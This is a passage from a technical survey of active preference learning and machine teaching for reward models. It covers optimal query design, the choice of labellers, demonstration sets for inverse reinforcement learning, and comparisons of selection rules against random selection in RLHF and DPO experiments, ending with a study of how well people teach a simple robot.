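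In the two-feature example, the most informative comparisons are those on the boundary. A learner that knows the length of w needs about 5,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding the angle to within 1°. No other choice of comparisons does better unless the responses differ more. The same limit applies to a teacher who chooses the comparisons but has other people label them. Such a teacher's only advantage is knowing from the start where the boundary is, which helps little here. Comparisons 15° from the boundary are still 81% as informative, so about 7,000 of them would be enough, and people answer them more reliably. Comparisons 60° from the boundary are only 6% as informative.

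A learner may be unsure of an answer because it doesn't know the reward or because the labeller's choice is close to random. The Stanford course separates the two with expected information gain, which is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain if the reward were known. Suppose the learner thinks that 15° and 75° are equally likely. For a query at 45°, it predicts even odds because the labeller would choose one response 82% of the time if 15° were correct and the other 82% of the time if 75° were. The expected gain is 0.31 bits.

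If the learner has narrowed the possibilities to 29° and 31°, people can hardly answer the questions that remain, and a query at 30° yields only about 0.0005 bits, or one bit per 2,000 labels.

Optimal design chooses comparisons by their combined information, and there are several criteria for what to optimise:

| Criterion | What it does |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | Minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights |
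| A-optimal | Minimises the average variance of the weights |
| E-optimal | Minimises the variance in the least certain direction |
| G-optimal | Minimises the largest variance among the predicted reward gaps |

Under the D-optimal criterion, a comparison's value is log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx), where Σ is the current covariance of the weights, so the criterion favors varied comparisons. Suppose the learner starts with one unit of information about each of two weights, and each label adds a quarter of a unit. The first label about accuracy is worth 0.22. After ten such labels, another is worth only 0.07, while a first label about clarity is still worth 0.22.

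Because p depends on the weights the learner is trying to find, the learner has to use its current estimates of them. For a neural network, the usual approach is to treat the reward as linear near the current parameters, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies the design approach to DPO and derives upper and lower bounds on how well the resulting language model performs.

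### How many labels an active learner needs

Most guarantees for active preference learning cover the worst case and don't improve when the problem is easy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proves a bound that depends on the particular problem. The learner has a fixed pool of response pairs and must predict the preferred response correctly for every pair, with probability at least 1 − δ.

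They object to the standard criteria because these consider only how uncertain each predicted gap is. Suppose the learner is confident that one pair's gap lies between 1 and 5, and that another's lies between −0.2 and 0.3. The first range is much wider, but it is entirely positive, so the learner is already confident about which response is better. The second range includes zero, so the next label should go to that pair.

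The main quantity in the bound is

ρ* = min over allocations of labels, max over pairs, of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

Here the variance is what the allocation would produce per label. A pair is hard when its gap is small compared with the uncertainty in estimating that gap, and ρ* measures the difficulty of the hardest pair under the best allocation. The number of labels is at most proportional to ρ* times logarithmic factors that depend on the smallest gap, the number of pairs and δ, plus further terms for the labels needed to get good initial estimates.

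The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in known features, labels that follow the assumed choice model, and no exact ties. The learner must also know in advance how close to certain the labels can get. At the end, it must collect a fresh label for every query from its main phase, because the confidence bound holds only if earlier answers don't influence which comparisons go into the final estimate.

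Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any learner that meets the same accuracy requirement on all such problems. For Bradley-Terry labels, the main term is within a constant factor of this bound. The factor depends on the largest reward gap and is about 2.8 if no gap exceeds 3, but about 51 if gaps can reach 6.

The other terms are less encouraging, since with 100 features and a 5% chance of failure, the initial phase alone would take more than 100 million labels as specified. Constants in such proofs are often very loose, however. The paper also offers a simpler greedy rule, which measures how far each pair's confidence interval extends on either side of zero, takes the smaller of the two distances, and always queries the pair for which it is largest.

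The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a method based on G-optimal design. Suppose there are d pairs, each of which depends on a different weight. All have a gap of 1 except one, whose gap is a small number ε. The G-optimal method gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

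But predicting every pair correctly is demanding, and arguably not always the right goal. The greedy rule uses half of those 200 labels on the pair where a wrong choice would lose the least reward. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model needs to rank responses finely, not just find the best one, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

### Choosing whom to ask

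If labellers differ in reliability, the learner can choose the labeller as well as the comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) finds that a less rational labeller is often more informative than a more rational one. (The paper's "teachers" only answer queries, so they are labellers in the sense used here.) Its model multiplies the reward gap by a rationality parameter β for each labeller, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

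This is because the labeller's mistakes reveal the size of the gap between the options. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational labeller always chooses A, and the learner finds out which is better but not by how much. If a labeller with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, the learner can infer that the gap is 1.

The Fisher information about the gap from one label is β²p(1 − p). For a given gap, it is largest when β times the gap is about 2.4, where the labeller is right about 92% of the time. If the gap is 1, a labeller with β = 10 makes almost no mistakes, but each label provides about a hundredth as much information as one from a labeller with β = 2.4.

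Barnett and colleagues find that a reliable labeller (high β) is most useful when the learner doesn't yet know which response is better, and a less reliable one (lower β) is more useful once the learner is fairly sure.

They tested this in a simulation of restaurant recommendations with three features: cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant is vegan-friendly. The learner asked for 100 randomly chosen comparisons from 21 simulated labellers with β between 0 and 4. Over 100 repetitions with different true weights, asking the labeller expected to reduce the error most worked better than always asking the most rational one or asking one at random. The β of the best labeller to ask fell as learning progressed.

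This advantage depends heavily on knowing β. If the learner assumes that β is 0.5 when it is 1, it will infer gaps twice as large as the true ones. The simulated labellers also shared the same preferences, and their mistakes followed the model exactly. With real people, an unexpected answer may reflect different taste or a misunderstanding, neither of which reveals the size of the gap. If the learner needs only the order of the responses, the extra information has little value. It matters more in RLHF, where the size of the rewards determines how far the language model moves from its starting point.

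Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the labeller together. Many of these methods assume that a labeller is equally reliable on every topic, but a newer one lets reliability vary with the type of conversation.

### Teaching a reward through demonstrations

A teacher can also convey a reward function by demonstrating good behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a competent agent act in various situations and infers the reward the agent is pursuing. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches the learner to behave well.

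Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the learner doesn't have to find the exact one. It only needs one that makes the teacher's policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) optimal. Brown and Niekum call the set of such rewards the policy's behavioural equivalence class. They exclude constant rewards, under which every policy would be optimal.

For a linear reward, this set is an intersection of half-spaces. Let μ(s, a) be the expected total of each feature if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy, with later features counting for less. If a is optimal, then for every alternative b

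w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

This has the same form as an error-free comparison, except that it uses expected totals instead of a response's features. Demonstrating one action therefore amounts to comparing it with each alternative.

Their method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first computes the teacher's optimal policy and all the half-spaces that define its equivalence class. It removes the half-spaces that the others imply. Then it generates possible demonstrations, finds which of the remaining half-spaces each one establishes, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most new ones until all are covered.

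Teaching is again a set cover problem, so greedy selection uses at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but that is the standard guarantee for a different problem, covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations.

An experiment compared SCOT with an older method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of plausible rewards and estimates that volume by random sampling. The experiment used 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, and each demonstration was a single action.

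| Method | Demonstrated actions | Wrong actions by the learner | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Older method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

SCOT saves computing time, not examples. It uses more demonstrations because the older method stops before the learner has enough information.

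SCOT also provides a standard for judging active learners. On 100 random grids with ten features, Brown and Niekum let learners request a demonstration from a situation they chose. Asking where they were most unsure of the right action worked no better than asking at random, but asking where their current policy might be losing the most reward came close to matching the teacher's sequence. In this setting, a good rule for asking made up for most of the teacher's advantage, though small grids with known features are an easy case.

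A learner can learn more from demonstrations if it knows that someone chose them to teach. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and a good choice for teaching. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than a standard learner did. But the same inference could mislead a learner if nobody chose the demonstrations carefully.

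The teacher also needs to know how the learner's world works. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) shows that one set of demonstrations may not work for two different learners. In its example, one learner can reliably reach a large reward, while the other usually fails to reach it and should settle for a smaller one. Whichever choice the teacher demonstrates will mislead one of the learners, and if the teacher skips the demonstration, neither learns what to do. In simpler learning tasks, however, a teacher can sometimes overcome differences between learners by showing more examples.

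A reward that produces the right behaviour in one environment may fail in another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends SCOT to several environments and kinds of feedback. Its method first picks environments that reveal different facts about the reward, then picks feedback within each. All these methods require a teacher who has the reward function and can compute the best behaviour under it, which nobody can do for a general-purpose assistant.

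### From linear rewards to neural networks

Researchers have also counted how many similarity comparisons a learner needs. In each comparison, called a triplet, the labeller says whether item A is more like B or C. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, studies a learner that must recover the matrix defining distances between items. Suppose the items have p features and the matrix has rank r, meaning that r independent directions affect the distances. A teacher who can construct any items needs on the order of r(r + 1)/2 + p − r + 1 triplets, while randomly drawn items require on the order of p(p + 1)/2 − 1. For p = 10 and r = 4, the formulas give 17 and 54. In an experiment of this size, 55 triplets were enough for most of the methods to match the predictions of the original matrix.

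These counts rely on exact ties. The teacher adjusts the items until A is exactly as far from B as from C, and the "equal" label then confines the matrix to a plane rather than to one side of it. A person couldn't reliably judge whether the two distances are exactly equal.

*Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries* (2024) gives upper bounds for a learner that asks its own triplet questions. The bounds cover any smooth distance function, but the learner recovers the function only approximately.

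Learners that minimise a penalised loss can need even fewer examples. Fitting a linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on feature differences, so by Liu and Zhu's result a single comparison can teach the direction of the weights. The penalty makes the weights point along the feature difference between the two responses. To teach a direction of 30° in the two-feature example, the teacher shows a preferred response that is 0.87 units more accurate and 0.5 units clearer than the other.

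People would find this comparison easy because the preferred response is better in both respects. For the same reason, the label would be the same at every angle between 0° and 90°, so the learner arrives at 30° only because the teacher chose that pair. If the learner then saw a true comparison in which the preferred response was more accurate and equally clear, its estimate would move towards 0°. Goldman and Mathias's test for collusion rules out such a change.

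No one has established a teaching dimension for neural reward models, with either comparisons or triplets. Existing results for preference data keep the features fixed. For example, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) counts the comparisons needed to force a chosen policy on a learner with fixed features. When training also changes the features, a comparison no longer divides the parameter space along a flat boundary. Many parameter settings produce the same rewards, and the one that training reaches can depend on the starting point and the order of the examples. A teacher would have to predict these effects to know which comparisons were enough.

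## RLHF experiments in which the model selects the comparisons

A neural network can select its own queries once it has a measure of its uncertainty, whereas no one can yet compute a teaching set for a neural reward model. Researchers have repeatedly tried letting the model select comparisons in RLHF, with conflicting results. In one large experiment, training on 10,000 model-selected comparisons produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. In another, random selection did better in most settings and took a twentieth of the time.

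Letting the model select comparisons is nearly as old as RLHF with neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour. They fitted several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. They also tested random queries to see how much this rule contributed, and found that random queries worked better in some tasks.

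### How the selection rules work

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common rule based on uncertainty. Each reward model in the ensemble predicts the chance that response A beats response B, and the learner queries the pair for which these predictions vary most. The variance is 0.11 if three models predict 90%, 50% and 10%, but 0 if all three predict 50%, even though 50% is the most uncertain prediction possible. The rule therefore skips pairs that all the models predict to be close.

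Training many reward models takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and Biyik train only one. They identify a few directions in which its parameters moved during training and track a probability distribution over positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities through noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each answer. The learner can then draw as many reward models as it needs from the distribution. In simulated control tasks, this method, called Preference EKF, used its queries at least as efficiently as four established methods and ran much faster. Zhou and Biyik did not test it on language models.

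Entropy rules measure how widely a language model's responses vary. The model samples several responses to a prompt and averages the negative logarithm of their probabilities. A high average means that the model spreads its probability over many responses. This measures uncertainty about what to write, not about which response people prefer, so a second step usually chooses the pair of responses to compare.

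Other rules work with a range for each response's reward. Melikidze and colleagues take the average prediction of an ensemble and add and subtract a multiple of its standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has four responses, with rewards between 3.8 and 4.2 for A, 3.5 and 4.1 for B, 0.5 and 3.5 for C, and 0.7 and 1.3 for D. The rules would choose these pairs:

| Rule | How it chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
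| InfoMax | The pair whose chance of preference is most uncertain | C and D (31% to 94%) |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws a reward from each range and takes the highest response, then redraws until a different response comes top | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The highest response in one draw and the lowest in another | Usually A and D |
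| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest optimistic quality gap: one response at the top of its range, the other at the bottom | A and C (a gap of 3.7) |

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options by comparing two at a time. Both search for the best response, so they tend to pair strong responses with each other.

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two selection rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, based on the delta learning hypothesis. Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either of them is. The rules therefore favour pairs with a large quality gap, whereas selection by Fisher information favours comparisons near even odds. When one response is much better than the other, people would nearly always choose it, so the label provides little information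 about the reward. But the pair still gives DPO a good response to make more likely and a bad one to make less likely.

### Thirty response models and one judge

Melikidze and colleagues compare these rules under the same conditions in their system, ActiveUltraFeedback. The responses come from 30 open models in 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each rule selects one pair of responses for each of about 60,000 prompts. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The ensemble trains on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

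Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO, and averaged the model's scores on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general answer quality. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models rank responses. The table shows gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. A gain of 0.01 is one percentage point.

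| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average quality gap | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback: the best of four random responses against one of the rest | 4 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin: the best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen: a fixed large and small model | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
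| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

InfoMax, which selects purely for uncertainty, did worse than random selection after DPO. It kept choosing small, older models, whose erratic quality is hard to predict. Its preferred responses scored only 3.67 on average, compared with 4.52 under random selection, so DPO was pushing the language model towards mediocre answers. DTS found excellent preferred responses, with an average of 4.86, but paired them with rejected responses that scored nearly as high, at 4.58. In the reward model results, InfoMax did about as well as random selection, which makes sense because the rule is designed to reduce uncertainty about the reward.

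Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the bandit rules. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match one trained on the complete original dataset.

This method reduces the number of labels but not the amount of computing. With 30 responses to each prompt, 5,000 pairs require 150,000 responses. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, or 120,000 for 60,000 pairs. The ensemble consists of 20 small networks that use the features of an existing 4-billion-parameter reward model, and the label count excludes the preference data used to train that model. The ensemble could probably distinguish good responses from bad ones almost from the start.

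Repeated runs gave lower figures. Over five random seeds, the average gain after DPO was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, both still more than twice the gain from random selection. But the reward model gains averaged 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main comparison. The apparent advantage in reward modelling may therefore come from luck and tuning. Melikidze and colleagues chose each active rule's settings from a grid of 12 combinations, using scores on the same benchmarks, while random selection has no settings to tune.

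The advantage after DPO is more robust. On three other prompt collections, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained between 0.088 and 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random selection. Much of this advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, on which DRTS gained 0.259 and random selection 0.077. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained an average of 0.083 and random selection 0.036.

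The training method mattered more than the selection rule. IPO and SimPO train on the same kind of comparisons as DPO but with different losses. DRTS led random selection by 0.081 with DPO, by 0.035 with IPO and by only 0.015 with SimPO, which is no more than the usual variation between SimPO runs. SimPO gained 0.166 with random pairs, more than DPO gained with any rule. A bad rule could still do serious damage. Training with IPO on InfoMax's pairs reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

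### A fixed pairing that needs no labels

For every prompt, DeltaQwen pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and marks the larger model's response as preferred. The learner does not choose the comparisons, and no labeller judges them. The person who designed the pairing acts as a rough sort of teacher, whose only knowledge of the target is the belief that the larger model answers better.

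DeltaQwen, a simple method, produced the largest gain after DPO, 0.137, but its lead over DRTS depends on AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, DeltaQwen's average gain is 0.077, slightly below the 0.083 for DRTS. Developers have also used the approach to train two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

DeltaQwen's pairs were the worst training data for a reward model, with a gain of 0.100 against 0.278 for random pairs. The same was true on the other three prompt collections. DeltaQwen also did worse than random selection with IPO (0.098 against 0.123) and SimPO (0.145 against 0.166).

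Melikidze and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of diversity in the pairs, which all come from the same two models. The reward model may learn to recognise the larger Qwen model's style, which would be enough to fit the training data but wouldn't help it rank responses from other models. In DPO, imitating the larger model's style may be useful in itself. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

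MaxMin's results suggest that the learner's uncertainty isn't essential to the gains either. In this method, the judge scores all 30 responses, and the best and worst form the pair. Its gain after DPO, 0.111, is close to the five-seed average for DRTS. The active rule helps by finding similar contrasts with two judged responses per prompt instead of 30. Unlike the fixed pairing, it also draws on many different models, so its data don't ruin a reward model.

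### Selecting among the model's own responses

A month after ActiveUltraFeedback, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported much less encouraging results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online DPO, which trains a model on responses it generates during training. Their active selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. From these, it takes the pairs whose responses differ most in implicit reward, the reward that DPO derives from the language model's probabilities.

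The experiments used four models with between 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5. Each combination was run with three seeds and scored by how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's. Accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was also tracked, to check that training hadn't damaged the model.

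Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six that used a judge from the GPT-5 family. For example, when GPT-5-mini judged the harmlessness of Qwen3-1.7B, the win rate was 85% with random selection and 66% with active selection. For Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 as the judge, the figures were 55% and 49%, so the model was no better after training with active selection than before. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

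Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy with random selection under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, its accuracy changed by less than half a point. The results with random selection varied greatly between seeds, which suggests that some runs collapsed while others went well. Under the other two judges, Gemma-2B did not collapse with either method.

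Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but their results on general instructions don't fit this suggestion well. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With another judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than 9 points under both methods.

The rule itself may be part of the problem. The implicit reward depends on how far training has changed a response's probability. At the start it is 0 for every response, so the differences contain no information. Later, a large difference often means that the model has already learned to rank the pair, and DPO makes only small updates on such pairs. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets about a tenth of the weight it would get at a margin of 0.

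In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the method by Muldrew and colleagues that inspired this rule. In the *ActiveDPO* experiments, that method did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, although it had worked well there in the first round. Lin, Verma and colleagues think large differences help early on, when many of them are wrong, and become less useful as the model improves.

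ActiveDPO selects comparisons by how they would change the model. For each response, it computes the gradient of the implicit reward, which is the direction in which the parameters would move to raise that reward. It then subtracts one response's gradient from the other's and measures how much of the difference lies in directions that earlier selections have not covered. The learner picks the pair with the highest value, updates its record of covered directions and repeats. The method follows the logic of optimal design but uses gradients in place of fixed features.

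The gradients of a large model are too big to store, so Lin and colleagues compute them for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and the rule would otherwise favour them.

In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the learner selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions. Across three models, training on pairs selected by ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher average rewards than training on randomly selected pairs. A reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment measures how quickly the language model learned to write responses that score highly on that reward model. Lin and colleagues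 note that the differences between selection methods tend to shrink for larger models.

Another of their experiments supports letting the learner influence the choice of comparisons. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B separately on each half of a dataset, then trained each resulting model on three sets of comparisons. One set gave the second model its best win rate and the first model its worst. A designer who fixes the comparisons without looking at the learner could easily pick the wrong set.

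### Selecting prompts instead of pairs

Some prompts, such as "Are you an AI assistant?", may not be worth labelling because nearly all of a model's responses will be equally good. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a way to find such prompts before anyone labels them. The model writes five responses, and a reward model predicts the chance that each response beats each of the others. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these chances from 50%, so it can be at most 0.25. With only two responses, a predicted chance of 95% would give a variance of about 0.20, and a chance of 55% would give 0.0025.

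Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. With the same constant, this limit is about four times as large for the first example as for the second. The theorem justifies dropping prompts with very low variance, but it doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts produce large updates.

The main experiment compared training two models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, on a random half, and on the half with the lowest variance. In every case, the response with the highest reward was preferred and the one with the lowest reward was rejected, so even the random half had pairs with a large contrast. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, training on the high-variance half beat training on the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points and training on the half with the largest reward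 gaps by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

Training on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all of them. But the experiment didn't test a random 10%, which might also have beaten the full dataset, since training on less data can help if longer training does harm. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this experiment as human annotations, but the labels come from the UltraFeedback dataset, which Melikidze and colleagues describe as synthetic data scored by a model.

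### Letting the model label the easy cases

In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use the labeller only for the hard cases and let the model label the rest. The model answers each reasoning problem several times. A response with the most common final answer is labelled as preferred, and one with the least common answer as rejected. If the model's answers mostly agree, it trains on this comparison. Otherwise, the pair goes to the labeller.

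A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. To catch such errors, CoAct sends the labeller some of the problems on which the model's answers agree, choosing those least similar to problems the labeller has already confirmed. The model also uses the confirmed problems as examples for writing new ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of their two models started with 23.5% correct answers. After four rounds, the results were:

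| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% |
| Entropy | 36.6% |
| Preference certainty | 37.3% |
| Preference certainty and entropy | 39.4% |
| CoAct | 43.6% |

Selection alone therefore added between 2.0 and 4.8 percentage points to the random result. CoAct's larger lead also reflects its additional training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, CoAct trailed random selection at first. The same model started at 4.6% and after one round reached 8.5% with CoAct, compared with 11.4% with random selection. Averaged over both models, CoAct's final gains over the starting models were 13.3 points on GSM8K and 8.2 on MATH.

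Xu and colleagues give a theorem for how much the self-made labels can help. Let N_o be the number of reliable labels, N_ai the number of self-made ones and ε the share of these that are wrong. The model's shortfall from the best possible policy when it uses only the reliable labels is then at least

√(1 + N_ai(1 − 2ε)² / N_o)

times its shortfall when it uses both. With 1,000 reliable labels and 4,000 self-made ones, 20% of them wrong, this factor is about 1.56. The theorem assumes that the errors are random noise. Repeated mistakes are not random, which is why CoAct has to go looking for them.

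### Why the results conflict

The best-tested explanation is that results depend on what the selection rule selects for. ActiveUltraFeedback kept the prompts, responses and judge the same and changed only the rule, and the gain after DPO ranged from 0.016 to 0.127 among the active rules. Rules that select for contrast between responses produce better DPO data than rules that select for uncertainty or for the best response. With SimPO, however, selecting for contrast hardly improved on random selection.

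But Oh and colleagues' rule also selects comparisons with large reward gaps, and it didn't help. The results may differ because ActiveUltraFeedback estimates the gap with an ensemble built on a separate, well-trained reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues use the language model's own implicit reward. Nobody has tested this directly by running both estimates on the same responses.

The pool of responses is another likely factor. Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS with different pools of response models. The gain after DPO was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest, 0.073 with the 15 smallest, and 0.017 with the 15 largest. When all the responses are strong, there is little contrast between them for the rule to select. Responses from a single model may be similar enough to cause the same problem.

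Oh and colleagues offer a nearly opposite explanation. They suggest that on-policy responses are so informative that random selection captures most of the benefit. They did not test this because they had no other pool to compare. ActiveUltraFeedback tested different pools, but that test had no random baseline. On-policy responses can't be the whole explanation, since ActiveDPO also used them and found gains over random selection.

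The choice of metric matters. The fixed Qwen pairing ranks first or last depending on whether the data train a language model with DPO or a reward model. A win rate can also rise while the model's responses degenerate. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 200 characters until all 16 sampled responses were empty, by which point the judge's win rate had climbed above 70%. GSM8K scores are harder to inflate because each problem has a known answer, and the rules based on entropy and preference certainty did beat random selection there. No experiment has compared the same rules on both kinds of metric while keeping everything else fixed.

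The effect of model size remains largely untested, since all the language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues observed that the methods perform more similarly on larger models, which suggests that the benefits might fade, but Oh and colleagues leave open what happens at 70 billion parameters or more.

The effect of human labels is also unknown. Oh and colleagues found that the results changed with the judge, but all of their judges were models. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with people on only 63% of comparisons in a check on AlpacaEval data. Since people make more mistakes on close comparisons, rules that select contrasting responses might have an even larger advantage with human labellers.

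A person's label may add little when the learner already predicts the answer with confidence. DeltaQwen uses no labels and still produces good data for DPO. Developers could count how often labellers overrule the ensemble on high-contrast pairs, and skip most of those labels if this is rare.

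## How well people choose examples, and what shared control guarantees

The teaching dimension assumes a perfect teacher, but few people teach perfectly, even when the target is a single number they have just been told. Suh and colleagues measured this shortfall in an experiment with 481 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

### Teaching a robot what a car may cost

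Participants taught an imaginary robot assistant which car prices were acceptable. In the threshold task, prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000, and anything up to $19,000 was acceptable. In the interval task, prices ran from $500 to $1,500, and the acceptable range was $1,260 to $1,360. Participants were told the target and that the robot knew it was looking for a threshold or a range, and they were asked to use as few examples as possible.

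Two examples identify the threshold, one showing that $19,000 is acceptable and one showing that $19,001 is not. The range takes four examples, one on each side of each limit. An active learner finds the threshold by bisection in 14 queries. It needs 26 queries for the range: 14 to find an acceptable price and 12 to find the two limits.

Some participants chose all the examples and decided when to stop, while others only answered the learner's queries. Under shared control, participants could first give as many examples as an optimal set contains (two or four), and the learner then queried them to resolve any remaining uncertainty. The results below exclude everyone who gave a wrong label, because the theory assumes that labels are correct.

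| | Threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone: taught with an optimal set | 12 of 38 (32%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Person alone: gave more examples than necessary | 11 of 38 (29%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| Person alone: stopped too early | 15 of 38 (39%) | 22 of 37 (59%) |
| Shared control: taught with an optimal set | 19 of 38 (50%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| Shared control: average number of labels | 6.6 | 13.1 |
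| Learner alone: number of labels | 14 | 26 |

Everyone under shared control finished, because the learner kept requesting labels until only one hypothesis was left. Shared control took, on average, about half as many labels as the learner needed alone.

People teaching alone began with an optimal set of examples about as often as people under shared control. They did so in 20 of 38 cases (53%) in the threshold task and 15 of 37 (41%) in the interval task, but eight and three of them, respectively, then kept adding examples. Shared control had a larger share of optimal teachers because it stopped people before they added more, not because they chose better examples. In a pilot, one person gave the four ideal examples and then every other acceptable price in the range.

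Many mistakes came from misunderstanding how the robot learned. Several people added a price from the middle of the range because they thought the robot needed a typical case. In the threshold task, some gave the lowest and highest acceptable prices, as if they were teaching a range.

Counting labels rather than time also makes teacher-chosen examples look more efficient than they are, because people gave 17.3 labels a minute when they answered queries and 2.8 when they chose the examples themselves. The interval task took about a minute either way (63 seconds when the learner chose and 56.5 when the person chose), but most people who chose their own examples stopped before finishing the task.

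### Showing people a good teaching set

The computer has no access to the target, but it can compute an optimal teaching set for a made-up one. Suh and colleagues used this approach to educate some of the teachers. Before teaching the $19,000 threshold, these participants read that they could teach a $20,000 threshold with two examples, $20,000 as acceptable and $20,001 as unacceptable. In the interval task, another group instead took a tutorial, with three short quizzes, on how each example narrows down the possible ranges.

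Education raised the share of optimal teachers in every condition, and the explanation raised it more than the worked examples did. Some people who saw only worked examples said they had copied the pattern. Many of those who gave an optimal set still added unnecessary examples.

Cakmak and Thomaz had found much the same on three other problems. People did not naturally produce the best examples, but they did considerably better when given a step-by-step strategy or a general rule of thumb.

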